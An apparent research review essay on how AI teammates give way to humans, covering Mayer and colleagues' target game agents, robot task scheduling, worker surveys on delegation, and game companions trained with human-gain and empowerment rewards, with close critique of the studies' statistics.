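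With 15 targets, the chance that there are two or more excellent targets rises to 51%. (If the game uses sixteen equal bins, the chance is 8% with few targets and 44% with 15.) A second excellent target, which the AI could take while the human goes for the first, is therefore rare with few targets but present about half the time with many.

The same distribution gives the average value of the best target on screen, the second-best and so on.

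| | Among 5 targets | Among 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Second-best | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Third-best | 4.6 | 8.7 |
| Fourth-best | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Lowest | 1.4 | 0.5 |

If the human is going for the best target and the AI can reach any of the others, the AI could take the second-best, as the Omit agent does. The second-best target is worth 2.8 points less than the best when there are 5 targets, but only 1.7 points less when there are 15. The AI gives up less by leaving the human's target alone when the next-best target is nearly as valuable. This may be why the Omit agent did slightly better relative to the Ignorant agent at density 15 than at density 5.

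Taking the worst target instead of the second-best shows the opposite pattern, with the loss growing from 5.3 points with 5 targets to 9.5 with 15. The difference is larger if the human is quick enough to get the best three. With 5 targets, the best and worst left for the AI are then worth an average of 2.9 and 1.4 points, so it loses only 1.5 by taking the worst. With 15, they are worth 7.7 and 0.5, so it loses 7.2. To make up for this, the human would have to score about 7 more points in the time the AI takes for one catch. That is unlikely, because the human was already going for the best targets and has no time for the ones the AI has passed up.

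The table simplifies real rounds. Some targets are out of reach, and there are often fewer on screen than the maximum because the game doesn't replace a caught target immediately. With a maximum of 5, there may be only two or three to choose from. If the players catch the best targets first, the rest are also worth less than the table suggests.

Mayer and colleagues point out that the Bottom-Feeder and Omit agents become nearly identical when so few targets are left. Suppose there are three targets, worth 9, 6 and 2, and the human clicks on the 9. Either agent can then choose only between the 6 and the 2. If the AI has time for both, the Omit agent catches the 6 first and the Bottom-Feeder catches the 2 first, but the team gets 17 points either way.

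The order in which the AI takes targets matters if the human finishes early or a target is about to leave. If the human catches the 9 and then gets to the 6 while the Bottom-Feeder is busy with the 2, the human has 15 points and the AI has 2. With the Omit agent, the team might also have scored 17, but with 9 points for the human and 8 for the AI. If the 6 leaves the circle before anyone gets to it, the team with the Bottom-Feeder scores only 11.

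Scarcity also helps explain why people did so well with the Delay agent at density 5, since catching targets faster doesn't make new ones appear faster. Suppose a person needs one second to choose a target and two seconds to reach it, while the AI needs only the two seconds to reach it. In three minutes, the AI could catch 90 targets and the person 60. If only 100 targets appear, an AI at full speed may leave as few as 10 for the person. An AI that waits one second before going after each target catches at most 60 and leaves at least 40.

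In the ideal case, the person and the AI catch all 100 targets between them whether or not the AI waits, so slowing it down only changes how they share the targets. In practice, some targets will leave the circle while the AI waits, which may be why the Delay agent's teams scored less than the Ignorant agent's. If 300 targets appear, which is more than enough to keep both players busy, the team catches 150 with the faster AI and 120 with the slower one, and the person catches 60 either way.

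In the first case, the supply of targets is limited, so an AI that holds back leaves some that the human can use. The limit in the second case is the players' time, and an AI mostly wastes its own time by holding back.

### A machine partner that kept its distance

Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, tested another form of giving way in a similarly simple game. Two players each moved a paddle left and right to deflect falling balls while also responding to occasional signals at the side of the screen. The study included 63 pairs of people and 288 person–machine teams. Each team played under three sets of instructions: to collaborate for a common score, to compete, and to deal only with balls of their own colour.

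People in the mixed teams played with one of three machine partners. One had learned by trial and error, with a reward for each ball it hit. Another calculated where and when it could intercept each ball. The third made the same calculation but avoided the human's position when the two were supposed to collaborate. Bennett and colleagues called this version "considerate". Like the Divide agent, it left the space around the human alone.

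The considerate machine made no meaningful difference to performance, perhaps partly because every ball was worth one point, so a machine that stayed away from the human could not leave anything especially valuable. Another possible reason is that Bennett and colleagues built all three machines to play about as well as people, so the human had less to gain when one held back than if the machine would otherwise have taken nearly everything. Their finding is compatible with the higher human scores with the Divide agent, because they mainly measured how many balls the team missed, not how many the human hit. Both experiments suggest that giving the human more room does little by itself to improve the team's result.

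The more useful part of their study is a benchmark that the target game lacks. Bennett and colleagues measured how many balls each player missed when playing alone. If two players work independently in the same space, a ball gets through only when both miss it, so their expected miss rate is the product of their separate rates. Suppose each misses 40% of the balls alone. Together they should miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they actually miss 25%, working as a team has raised their miss rate 9 percentage points above that benchmark, even though they still do better than either player alone.

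All types of team did worse than this benchmark. Pairs of people who collaborated could handle about one ball fewer at a time than two independent players should have managed. Still, their miss rate was 5.3 percentage points lower when they collaborated than when they competed. In teams with a machine, the difference was only 0.6 points. People who collaborated spread out across the screen, and they tended to miss fewer balls when their movements matched less closely. People also spread out when they played with a machine, but less. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the machines could neither take part in a shared strategy nor adapt to one, and that people may have made less effort to collaborate as a result.

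In the experiment with the five agents, Mayer and colleagues compared the Omit agent's teams only with other teams. No person or agent played a scored round alone, so the experiment can't show that a team did better than either partner would have done alone. They still call the Omit agent's results evidence of complementarity.

In the earlier single-player study, Karny and colleagues measured what the AI could do alone by running a second copy of the planner in the background while each person played. The copy received the same sequence of targets, and they compared the two scores. The same method would show whether a person and a Bottom-Feeder agent score more together than the planner does alone. With 15 targets on screen, the person would have to make up for nearly everything the agent skips.

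## Do people prefer a partner that leaves them the valuable targets?

In Mayer and colleagues' first experiment, people liked the Bottom-Feeder agent when there were few targets but not when there were many. At each target density, each player chose once between the two agents they had just played with. The table shows how often players chose each agent.

| | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
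|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

The Ignorant agent was unpopular at both densities, although its teams scored the most when targets were scarce. In direct comparisons, between 71% and 86% of players preferred each of the other four agents to it. This is good evidence that people like a partner that gives way to them in some form, but the evidence that they want it to leave them the most valuable targets is much weaker.

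People also didn't favour the agents they scored best with. With 5 targets, players scored most with the Delay agent, but 77% of those who compared it with the Omit agent preferred Omit. With 15 targets, they scored most with the Bottom-Feeder, which ranked fourth of five in popularity.

### Bottom-Feeder against Omit

The most informative comparison is between the Bottom-Feeder and Omit agents, which differ only in how they value the targets that the human hasn't chosen. Mayer and colleagues report the result of each pairing in their preprint.

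| Players who chose the Bottom-Feeder over | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 82% | 71% |
| Delay | 67% | 48% |
| Divide | 61% | 39% |
| Omit | 56% | 16% |

Only about 29 people compared these two agents. With 5 targets, about 16 chose the Bottom-Feeder and 13 chose Omit. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 70% of the time. With 15 targets, only about 5 people chose the Bottom-Feeder, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.1% of the time.

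The experiment therefore doesn't show that people with few targets to choose from want their partner to leave them the best ones. They may have liked the Bottom-Feeder just because it didn't go after the target they had clicked on, and Omit didn't either. Consistent with this, the same share of players preferred the Bottom-Feeder to the Ignorant agent as preferred Omit to it (82% with 5 targets and 71% with 15).

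The near tie at density 5 is also unsurprising. The two agents behave almost identically when few targets are left, so players may not have noticed a difference.

At density 15, the figures are less consistent. If everyone ranked the agents on a single scale, two agents that did equally well against a third should be about equally popular in a direct comparison. Yet 84% of players preferred Omit to the Bottom-Feeder. Chance may explain some of this, since a percentage based on 29 people can easily be wrong by 15 points. The comparison may also affect what people notice. Players who have just worked with the Ignorant agent may be relieved to have any partner that keeps off their targets. But after a round with Omit, which keeps off their targets and also catches good ones, the Bottom-Feeder's choices may just look odd.

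The same people compared these two agents at both densities. The share who chose the Bottom-Feeder was 40 percentage points higher when targets were scarce, so at least two in five must have preferred the Bottom-Feeder at the low density and Omit at the high one.

### What predicted a choice

Mayer and colleagues used a regression model to work out which differences between two agents predicted a player's choice. The model gives each agent a utility, a number that represents how attractive it is, and converts the difference between two utilities into odds:

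log(chance of choosing X ÷ chance of choosing Y) = utility of X − utility of Y

If the two agents' utilities are equal, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If X's utility is higher by 1, X has about a 73% chance. An agent's utility is a weighted sum of several measurements, and the analysis estimates the weights from people's choices.

One version of the model used five measurements from the game: the human's score, the AI's score, score inequality (the absolute difference between the two scores), the number of times the players' paths crossed, and the number of "steals", in which the AI caught a target that the human was already pursuing.

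| | Weight with 5 targets (Bayes factor) | Weight with 15 targets (Bayes factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Steals | −0.75 (8,102) | −0.20 (2.5) |
| Score inequality | −0.30 (7.1) | −0.47 (272) |
| Human's score | +0.26 (1.2) | +0.13 (1.3) |
| AI's score | +0.33 (1.4) | +0.06 (0.8) |
| Path crossings | −0.05 (1.0) | 0.00 (0.6) |

A negative weight means players were less likely to choose an agent with a higher value on that row's measurement. The Bayes factors show how strong the evidence is that each measurement matters at all.

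When targets were scarce, steals had by far the clearest effect. When targets were plentiful, there was strong evidence of an effect only for score inequality. Players rarely want the same target when there are plenty, so an agent has less chance to make a good impression by avoiding the human's targets, and people may pay more attention to the scores.

Mayer and colleagues' data provide little evidence on whether people's preferences are driven by their own performance or the AI's. The Bayes factors for the two scores lie between 0.8 and 1.4, and a value of 1 would favor neither answer. This is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that neither score drives preferences.

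Score inequality is also hard to separate from the scores themselves. Suppose a player gets 30 points alongside an agent that gets 45, then 36 points alongside one that gets 39. If the player prefers the second agent, the reason could be the smaller gap or the six extra points. As long as the AI is ahead, the gap is the AI's score minus the human's, so only rounds in which the human was ahead let the model separate a dislike of inequality from a wish for more points.

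Mayer and colleagues also report that people minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it, and they think this could reflect a wish to lead the team. The evidence is a chart that plots each agent's average score against its human partners' average score and marks how popular the agent was. The regression can't confirm the pattern because it uses the absolute score difference, which is the same whether a person is ten points ahead or ten points behind. The chart covers only five agents at two densities, so it is suggestive at best.

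A second version of the model replaced the game measurements with players' answers to the eight questions about each agent. It correctly predicted 84% of choices at density 5 and 81% at density 15, compared with 62% at both densities for the version based on game measurements. Mayer and colleagues tested each version on choices they had not used to estimate its weights. With 5 targets, people tended to choose the agent that felt more like a teammate and played more like they did. With 15, they tended to choose the one that was more fun and easier to play with. Their ratings of an agent's competence had no clear effect on their choices at either density.

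These ratings predict choices well partly because the ratings and the choices are nearly the same thing. Somebody who has already decided that they like Purple-Bot will probably also say it was fun. The 62% figure is lower but may be more useful to a designer, because a programmer can change steals and score gaps.

Players also explained their choices in writing, and most wrote about teamwork. One person liked the Bottom-Feeder because it "seemed to just let me get any of the targets that I wanted", a description that would also fit the Omit agent. Few people mentioned fun, ease or a similar playing style, although ratings of all three helped predict their choices.

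### Why the Bottom-Feeder lost its appeal

Mayer and colleagues think the Bottom-Feeder became less popular at density 15 because its strategy was visibly wasteful. With 15 targets, a player could see the agent's cross-hairs on a nearly worthless target while much better ones drifted towards the edge. The agent often had nothing better to take when there were only 5 targets and the human had already chosen.

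The human's lead may also have grown too large. If the human always catches the best target on screen and the AI the worst, the human gains about 8 more points per catch than the AI with 5 targets, and about 11 more with 15. Real rounds don't follow this pattern exactly, but someone who scores nearly all the team's points may feel that they don't have a partner. The regression is consistent with this, since score inequality had a stronger effect with 15 targets.

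These explanations are hard to tell apart because each time the agent catches a worthless target, it both wastes a few seconds and falls further behind the human. Waste seems more likely, though. If people care less about being ahead than about being behind, a large human lead shouldn't reduce support for the Bottom-Feeder so much. The effect of score inequality could also come largely from the Ignorant agent, which scored the most of the five agents while its human partners scored the least.

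An experiment could settle this by hiding the individual scores and showing only the team's total. If people still preferred Omit by a wide margin, the size of their lead over the agent probably wouldn't be the reason. Another experiment could use an agent that catches good targets, but so slowly that the human leads by as much as with the Bottom-Feeder. If people liked that agent, it would suggest that a large lead doesn't bother them much and that they object to seeing a partner waste its time.

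### A bonus for the team's score

Everyone in the first experiment received the same payment, so players had little reason to care about the score. They had also answered eight questions about the agents just before choosing, which might have made them think more about teamwork. To address both problems, Mayer and colleagues ran a second experiment with 93 people. They offered a $2 bonus to players whose team score over all four rounds was in the top half of their group. Each player also answered the questions before choosing in one half of the session and after choosing in the other.

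Whether people rated the agents before or after choosing between them made little difference to how well their choices could be predicted. The ratings predicted 78% of choices when they came first and 79% when they came afterwards, and the game measurements predicted 62% either way. However, people who rated the agents before choosing slightly favoured the one they had met first, while those who chose straight away slightly favoured the one they had just played with.

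The overall choices were somewhat different from those in the first experiment.

| | First experiment, both densities | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | 64% | 74% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 49% | 59% |
| Delay | 58% | 43% |
| Divide | 59% | 42% |
| Ignorant | 22% | 31% |

The combined figure of 49% for the Bottom-Feeder doesn't match the separate figures for each density. Every player compared the same two agents once at each density, so the combined figure should be the average of 67% and 44%, or about 56%. The Delay agent's combined figure is 58%, but the average of 50% and 54% is 52%. The other three combined figures match their averages. If the separate figures are correct, the Bottom-Feeder was the third most popular agent in the first experiment rather than the fourth, and its share rose by only about 3 points in the second. Mayer and colleagues found no reliable change for the Bottom-Feeder,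 so the discrepancy doesn't affect their main conclusions.

They suggest that the bonus pushed people towards agents that were both considerate and good at scoring. This would explain why Omit gained support, since its teams scored about as much as the Ignorant agent's. If the bonus had made people care only about points, we would expect many of them to switch to the Ignorant agent, but it remained the least popular.

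The evidence that the bonus changed anything is weaker than it appears. Mayer and colleagues report a Bayes factor above 100 for Omit's rise from 64% to 74%. But if they assigned the agents evenly, only about 230 choices in the first experiment and 75 in the second involved Omit. With so few choices, a 10-point rise is less than twice the typical chance difference, which is hard to reconcile with such a high Bayes factor. The second group was also older, averaging 43 years instead of 35, and included nobody who played without a bonus.

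The bonus also gave people no reason to choose a better-scoring partner. They had already finished their rounds with both agents when they chose, and they played with both again at the other density regardless of their choice. The experiment shows which agent people liked after playing for money. A more revealing test would let them choose a partner for one last round and pay them according to the score.

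### Preferred work and idle time

In the target game, everyone can see what each target is worth. Outside games, the "best" task might be the most important, the best paid or the most enjoyable, and a person may want to do a job that a teammate does better.

Gombolay, Huang and Shah (2015), in *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences*, studied such a case with a robot that assigned the work in a team made up of itself, a participant and an experimenter. The team assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts, and somebody had to fetch and inspect each kit before anyone could build it. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could do both jobs. Most participants said they preferred building. In one session the robot gave participants almost entirely the kind of work they preferred, in another it gave them almost entirely the other kind, and in a third it ignored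 their preferences.

At the end of the study, participants said they would rather work with a robot that followed their wishes than with one that ignored them, and they least liked the idea of one that did the opposite. But in the ratings after each session, they felt more strongly that the robot didn't understand what they were trying to accomplish when it had followed their wishes than when it had done the opposite.

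This is probably because the robot gave people less to do when it followed their wishes. They averaged 373 seconds of work in that session, compared with 448 seconds when they got the jobs they had not wanted. The experimenter was usually the faster builder, so the most efficient plan was for the experimenter to do most of the building while the participant fetched more of the parts. Participants who insisted on building spent more of the session waiting.

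*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) reports the same experiment again and adds another that separates the effects of preference and workload. Eighteen people each worked under four schedules, in which the robot gave them either the work they preferred or the work they didn't, and either kept them busy or gave them about half as much to do. According to the table of results, preferred work improved people's answers to 10 of the 21 questions about the robot and the team, and more work improved their answers to 12. (The paper's text has these two numbers reversed.) When people had plenty of work they liked, they felt more strongly that the team had finished as quickly as possible, although all four schedules took about the same time.

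Gombolay and colleagues warn designers that giving people more of their favourite tasks but less work overall may do more harm than giving them tasks they like less. They analysed the effects of task preference and workload separately, so their results don't show which matters more when a designer has to choose between them. The three schedules in the first experiment also took about the same time, so neither experiment can show whether people would accept a slower team in exchange for tasks they prefer.

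These experiments only partly resemble the target game. The robot couldn't build, so it gave up nothing by leaving that work to the participant. Only the experimenter could have given up desirable work. The participants were also young people from a local university, and Gombolay and colleagues point out that workers who are often tired might welcome some idle time.

But the finding about workload suggests another reason why the Ignorant agent was unpopular. An AI that quickly clears the screen when there are few targets leaves its partner with little to do, even if it never steals a target. The Bottom-Feeder avoids this problem when targets are plentiful, because it leaves the human more good targets than they can catch.

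Another of their experiments, with 20 people, shows a drawback of having a machine decide who does what. Partway through the task, the experimenters stopped the team and asked participants what each member had done so far. Those whose robot had assigned all the work made an average of 7.9 mistakes, compared with 3.4 for those who had assigned it themselves. With the Omit agent, the human picks a target first and the agent plans around that choice. This might help people keep track of what the team is doing, although nobody has tested this in the target game.

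### Which tasks workers want to hand over

The closest workplace equivalent of the Bottom-Feeder would be an AI that takes on the tasks people value least. Surveys suggest that many workers would welcome one.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the 844 tasks.

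When workers rated their wish to hand over a task at 3 or above, their most common reason was to free up time for high-value work (69% of those answers). Other reasons were that the task was repetitive (47%) or stressful (26%). Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28). In the arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had an average rating above 3. Several people in that field said they wanted help organising their work but not with the creative part.

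Few workers wanted the AI to do some tasks alone while they did the rest. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with the AI on the same task. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. These preferences limit the comparison with the target game, in which the partners never work on a target together.

In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers whether particular tasks felt pointless, made no difference, or existed only to satisfy bureaucracy, among other things. The questions drew on David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", work that seems meaningless to the people who do it. Workers' wish to hand a task to an AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale for each standard deviation increase in the task's pointlessness score. They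 also thought that such tasks needed less human involvement, and they wanted an AI that would do them quickly and simply.

Work that people find less meaningful can still matter, though. One nurse in the survey found it highly purposeful to order and interpret diagnostic tests, but less meaningful to record patients' vital signs. Hospitals need both, and a wrong number in a patient's record can lead to a wrong diagnosis. An AI that took over the nurse's records would be doing necessary work, whereas the Bottom-Feeder's catches in the target game are worth little to the team by definition. So leaving people the work they prefer needn't be as wasteful as chasing low-value targets.

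AI may not end up doing these tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) appears to use the same 202 workers and 171 tasks. It estimates each task's exposure to AI from a patent-based measure, where an exposed task is one that AI could plausibly do or speed up considerably. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. This doesn't mean that AI has taken the enjoyable tasks away, since a worker may like a creative task even more with some help. But if companies automate whatever is technically easiest, the result could resemble the Ignorant agent more than the Bottom-Feeder.

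Similarly, Shao and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much workers wanted to hand over a task and how well experts thought AI could do it. When they matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey, 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little wish to automate.

People's preferences outside work follow a similar pattern. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 possible uses, from planning trips to managing money and getting emotional support. The more people worried that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do an activity for them, the less of that activity they wanted it to do. This held after the researchers accounted for how much people trusted the AI and how much money they expected to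 save.

Many respondents who wanted some automation still wanted to take part. In 66% of their answers about how the AI should work, they wanted it to help, suggest or work alongside them, and in 48% they wanted it to do at least some of the task itself. Many answers included both requests. Respondents explicitly asked to approve the result or keep the final say in only 9% of answers, although others may have taken that for granted.

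All four surveys asked people to imagine an AI rather than giving them one to work with. Workers who said an AI should take the dull tasks had not yet seen it do those tasks badly, or spent a week doing only the difficult ones themselves.

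## What happens when a game-playing AI learns to give up resources to its human teammate?

Mayer and colleagues wrote their agents' rules by hand, but an AI can also learn when to give way. Some of the best evidence for this comes from video games, whose designers have long had to decide how much a computer-controlled companion should do.

### Companions that help too much

In *Sarah and Sally*, Černý (2015) built a puzzle game to find out whether people would enjoy playing with a skilled AI companion. The player controls Sarah, who fits into small spaces, and the AI controls Sally, who can lift Sarah. Neither can finish a level alone.

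The AI looked for the sequence of moves for both characters with the lowest total penalty, and Černý had to adjust the penalties to make it a pleasant partner. When switching turns carried a high penalty, Sally would walk a long way to fetch a key that was close to Sarah. Černý got better results by removing that penalty. Idle turns were also hard to balance. The AI could do so much that the player felt redundant if the penalty for leaving the player idle was too low, and it could seem lazy if the penalty for its own idle turns was too low.

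Černý analysed questionnaires from 28 people, who controlled both characters in some levels and played with the AI in others. They agreed that Sally was helpful in 93% of answers and that she was likeable in 82%. They said they had fun in 95% of answers about levels where they controlled both characters and in 83% of answers about levels with the AI, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Černý suspects that a companion who helps too well reduces the player's sense of achievement. One player found it "annoying to wait for what she needs me to do".

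Better communication may help. In *F.A.C.U.L* (2025), players of the shooting game *Arena Breakout: Infinite* tried an AI companion that understood orders in ordinary language. They enjoyed playing with it or with random human teammates more than playing alone or with a companion whose orders they chose from a menu.

A companion in a shooting game also has to choose which enemy to attack, and leaving the best target to the player can be a mistake. Suppose two players face two enemies. Each enemy has 10 points of health and does 1 point of damage per second until it dies, and each player removes 1 point of health per second. If the players attack different enemies, both enemies survive for 10 seconds and do 20 points of damage in total. If the players attack the same enemy first, one enemy dies after 5 seconds and the other after 10, so the enemies do only 15 points of damage.

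Tremblay, Dragert and Verbrugge (2014), in *Target Selection for AI Companions in FPS Games*, therefore recommend that the whole team attack the enemy with the highest threat score:

threat = enemy's attack strength × (all enemies' combined health − this enemy's health)

This favours enemies that do a lot of damage but die quickly. In simple turn-based simulations, where a program also played the part of the player, the rule found the best possible plan about half the time, and the team never ended with over 8% less health than under the best plan. A companion that just copied the player's choice did badly when the player chose badly.

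Leaving the best target to the human makes more sense when the partners can't share it. Only one partner can catch a target in Mayer and colleagues' game, whereas two players who shoot at the same enemy both contribute.

### Learning from human gain

For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Gao, Liu and colleagues at Tencent trained an AI to help its human teammate in *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They started with Wukong, an existing agent trained only to win.

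Černý's experiment has been cited as evidence that people enjoy a game more when the AI acts as a sidekick. But the experiment didn't compare a sidekick with a more dominant AI, and the players had slightly more fun when they controlled both characters themselves.

Gao and colleagues' simplest example is a better argument for giving up resources to a teammate. An AI and a person are trying to get a coin, and they stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the AI can move. The AI can push the obstacle towards the person and take the coin, or pull it back so that the person can take it. The team succeeds either way, but the person may enjoy it more if they take the coin themselves.

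The researchers asked 30 experienced *Honor of Kings* players what they wanted from the game. The most popular goal was a high "MVP score", which rates individual performance. It got more votes than winning the match. Players also wanted to take part in more fights, have more "highlights" such as killing several opponents in a row, and collect more resources. The researchers chose these four personal goals for the AI to support.

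The method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, has two stages. In the first, ordinary Wukong agents play alongside a program that imitates a human. A neural network learns to predict, from any point in a match, how well this simulated human will do on the personal goals. Its prediction is the baseline for what the human can expect to achieve beside an ordinary agent.

In the second stage, the agent learns to improve on that baseline. Human gain is what the human can expect after the agent's action minus what they could have expected beside the ordinary agent:

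Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀ᴴ(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the agent's action. Gᴴ is the total reward the human earns for personal goals from then on, with later rewards counting less. E is the average over everything that might happen next, and V₀ᴴ is the baseline from the first stage. The subtraction resembles marginal contribution, but it uses the human's results instead of the team's and compares the agent with an ordinary agent instead of with no agent.

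Suppose the human's expected score is 4 points when playing with an ordinary agent. If the new agent leaves a monster for the human and the expected score rises to 5, the gain is 1. If it takes the monster and the expected score drops to 3.5, the gain is −0.5.

Another network estimates the average gain from the agent's helpful actions in that situation, and the method subtracts that average too. If the agent is equally likely to leave the monster, for a gain of 1, or to help in a fight, for a gain of 3, the average is 2. Leaving the monster scores 1 − 2 = −1, and helping in the fight scores 3 − 2 = +1. An action that makes no difference to the human scores −2. The agent therefore learns to look for the most useful kind of help.

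The agent also has to keep winning, so its training score is the usual score for playing well plus twice this human-centred score. Gao and colleagues found that training only with the simulated human weakened the agent's play, so they used all-agent teams in half of the training matches.

In one example, a player went after a monster that gives a temporary bonus when killed. The ordinary Wukong agent competed for the monster and took it, but the new agent left it alone and the player got it. The predicted gain was positive while the new agent held back and highest when the player succeeded.

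In another example, the new agent followed a player and helped them achieve a highlight, while Wukong ignored the player. So the agent learned several ways to help, including leaving resources to the human.

### The trial with 30 players

The same 30 people then tested the agents. Half ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%, so the trial included no beginners. Each person played 20 matches, some with four Wukong agents as teammates and others with four of the new agents, without knowing which they had. The opponents were always four Wukong agents and the simulated human. Gao and colleagues slowed all the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to match strong human players.

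| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Overall rating of teammates (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

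Players did better on all four personal goals with the new agent than with Wukong, but won fewer matches. The weaker group did better on all four goals with the new agent than the stronger group did with Wukong. Both groups also rated the new agent's behaviour as more reasonable.

There were too few matches to tell whether the drop in wins is more than chance. If the players divided their matches evenly, each group played 150 with each type of agent, and wins fell from 78 to 70 in the stronger group and from 51 to 45 in the weaker one. The new agent's teams therefore won 14 fewer matches out of 300. If the two agents were equally good at winning, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The results are compatible with anything from a true drop of 12 percentage points to a true improvement of 3. Reliably detecting a drop of 5 points would take roughly 1,600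 matches with each agent.

Better evidence comes from simulations in which each agent played 10,000 matches with the simulated human. The new agent won slightly less often in those matches too, so the drop in win rate is probably real. Nobody knows how large it is with human players, who can adapt to an agent in ways that the simulated human can't.

The resource figures are also less certain than they look, because the improvements are below 1 while the standard deviations are nearly 3. If those deviations describe differences between players, 15 people per group would be too few to show an improvement unless the analysis compared each player's own results across the two agents. Gao and colleagues call the improvements significant but report no such comparison. The gains in MVP score, participation and highlights are much larger relative to the variation.

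Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lower win rate. But each person played only about ten matches with each agent, so a drop of 5 percentage points would have meant about half a win fewer. Participants could hardly have noticed that, even though they earned a $2 bonus for each win on top of $5 per match. Their ratings show that they liked the help but don't show whether they would accept losing more often to get it. The instructions had also told them that their teammates would help with their personal goals, which may have made Wukong more disappointing.

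### The agent that followed the player around

Gao and colleagues also trained a version that added the human's rewards to the agent's own. In simulations, it improved the human's personal results but lost so many more matches that the researchers left it out of the trial with people.

It had learned to follow the simulated human through the whole match. This helped the human take part in fights and achieve highlights, but left the agent less able to do its own job. The successful version also followed the human more than Wukong did, but mostly when it could help.

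Gao and colleagues blame the failure on the agent getting credit for things the human would have achieved anyway, but this can't be the whole explanation. As with a difference reward, the agent's action doesn't affect the number subtracted, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The same is true of the average gain. The failed version's training also subtracted a baseline, but that baseline predicted the human's results alongside the agent being trained rather than the ordinary agent. With unlimited data and exact calculations, both versions should push the agent in the same direction.

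In practice, training uses limited samples and restricts how much the agent can change at each step, so the choice of baseline can still affect what the agent learns. The experiment shows that the new method worked better, but it doesn't show why.

When Gao and colleagues gave the human's goals more weight, the simulated human did better on those goals but the team won less often. With too much weight, even the human's MVP score fell, because the team lost so often.

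Gao and colleagues therefore added a switch that can turn the helping behaviour off. Wukong already has a network that estimates how well the match is going. The agent helps the human with personal goals when this estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise concentrates on winning. The threshold ranges from 0, where the agent always helps, to 1, where it never does. In simulations, raising the threshold led to more wins but worse personal results. They suggest setting it according to what the human cares about, but they haven't tested the switch with people.

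A single threshold may not be the best rule. Leaving a monster to the human is unlikely to change the result if the team is almost certain to win or almost certain to lose. It matters most in a close match. A better rule might be to estimate how much each concession would reduce the chance of winning, and have the agent concede whenever the reduction is small.

### Helping without knowing the goal

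Gao and colleagues could ask players what they wanted and count how often the players got it. An AI that doesn't know a person's goal can instead try to keep as many options open to that person as possible.

*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) bases this on empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach within a set number of steps. Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3, while someone who can reach only two has an empowerment of 1. More generally, empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the resulting state.

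In one of their simulations, blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and an AI could move the blocks. When the AI had to guess the person's goal from two possibilities, one of them correct, it always helped the person reach it. When it considered every square a possible goal, the person succeeded half the time. The AI sometimes put a block on the real goal by mistake, and the person then waited beside it without giving further clues. With an AI that maximised empowerment, the person always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the AI had only two goals to consider.

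Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft while sharing the controls with an AI that couldn't see the landing site. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the AI's training included a bonus based on empowerment and 17% of the time when it didn't. The AI trained with the bonus kept the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. But when the bonus was too large, the AI overrode the pilot and hovered instead of landing.

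A similar problem would arise in the target game. An AI that maximizes only the number of targets the human can reach would treat a target worth 10 the same as one worth 1, so it would have no reason to prefer leaving the more valuable one. It would also catch nothing, because every catch removes one of the human's options.

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), a helper learned to increase the number of states another agent could reach. In one test, it held a door open so that the other agent could get to an apple. In another, the apple was at the end of a narrow corridor. Some helpers that looked only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance, because the other agent would have had fewer places to go inside the corridor. Helpers that looked further ahead did not block it.

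In experiments without people, the method worked about as well in a foraging game as training the helper on the other agent's actual rewards. It worked better in a game of tag, probably because the number of escape routes gave the helper constant feedback, while being caught happened less often.

### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

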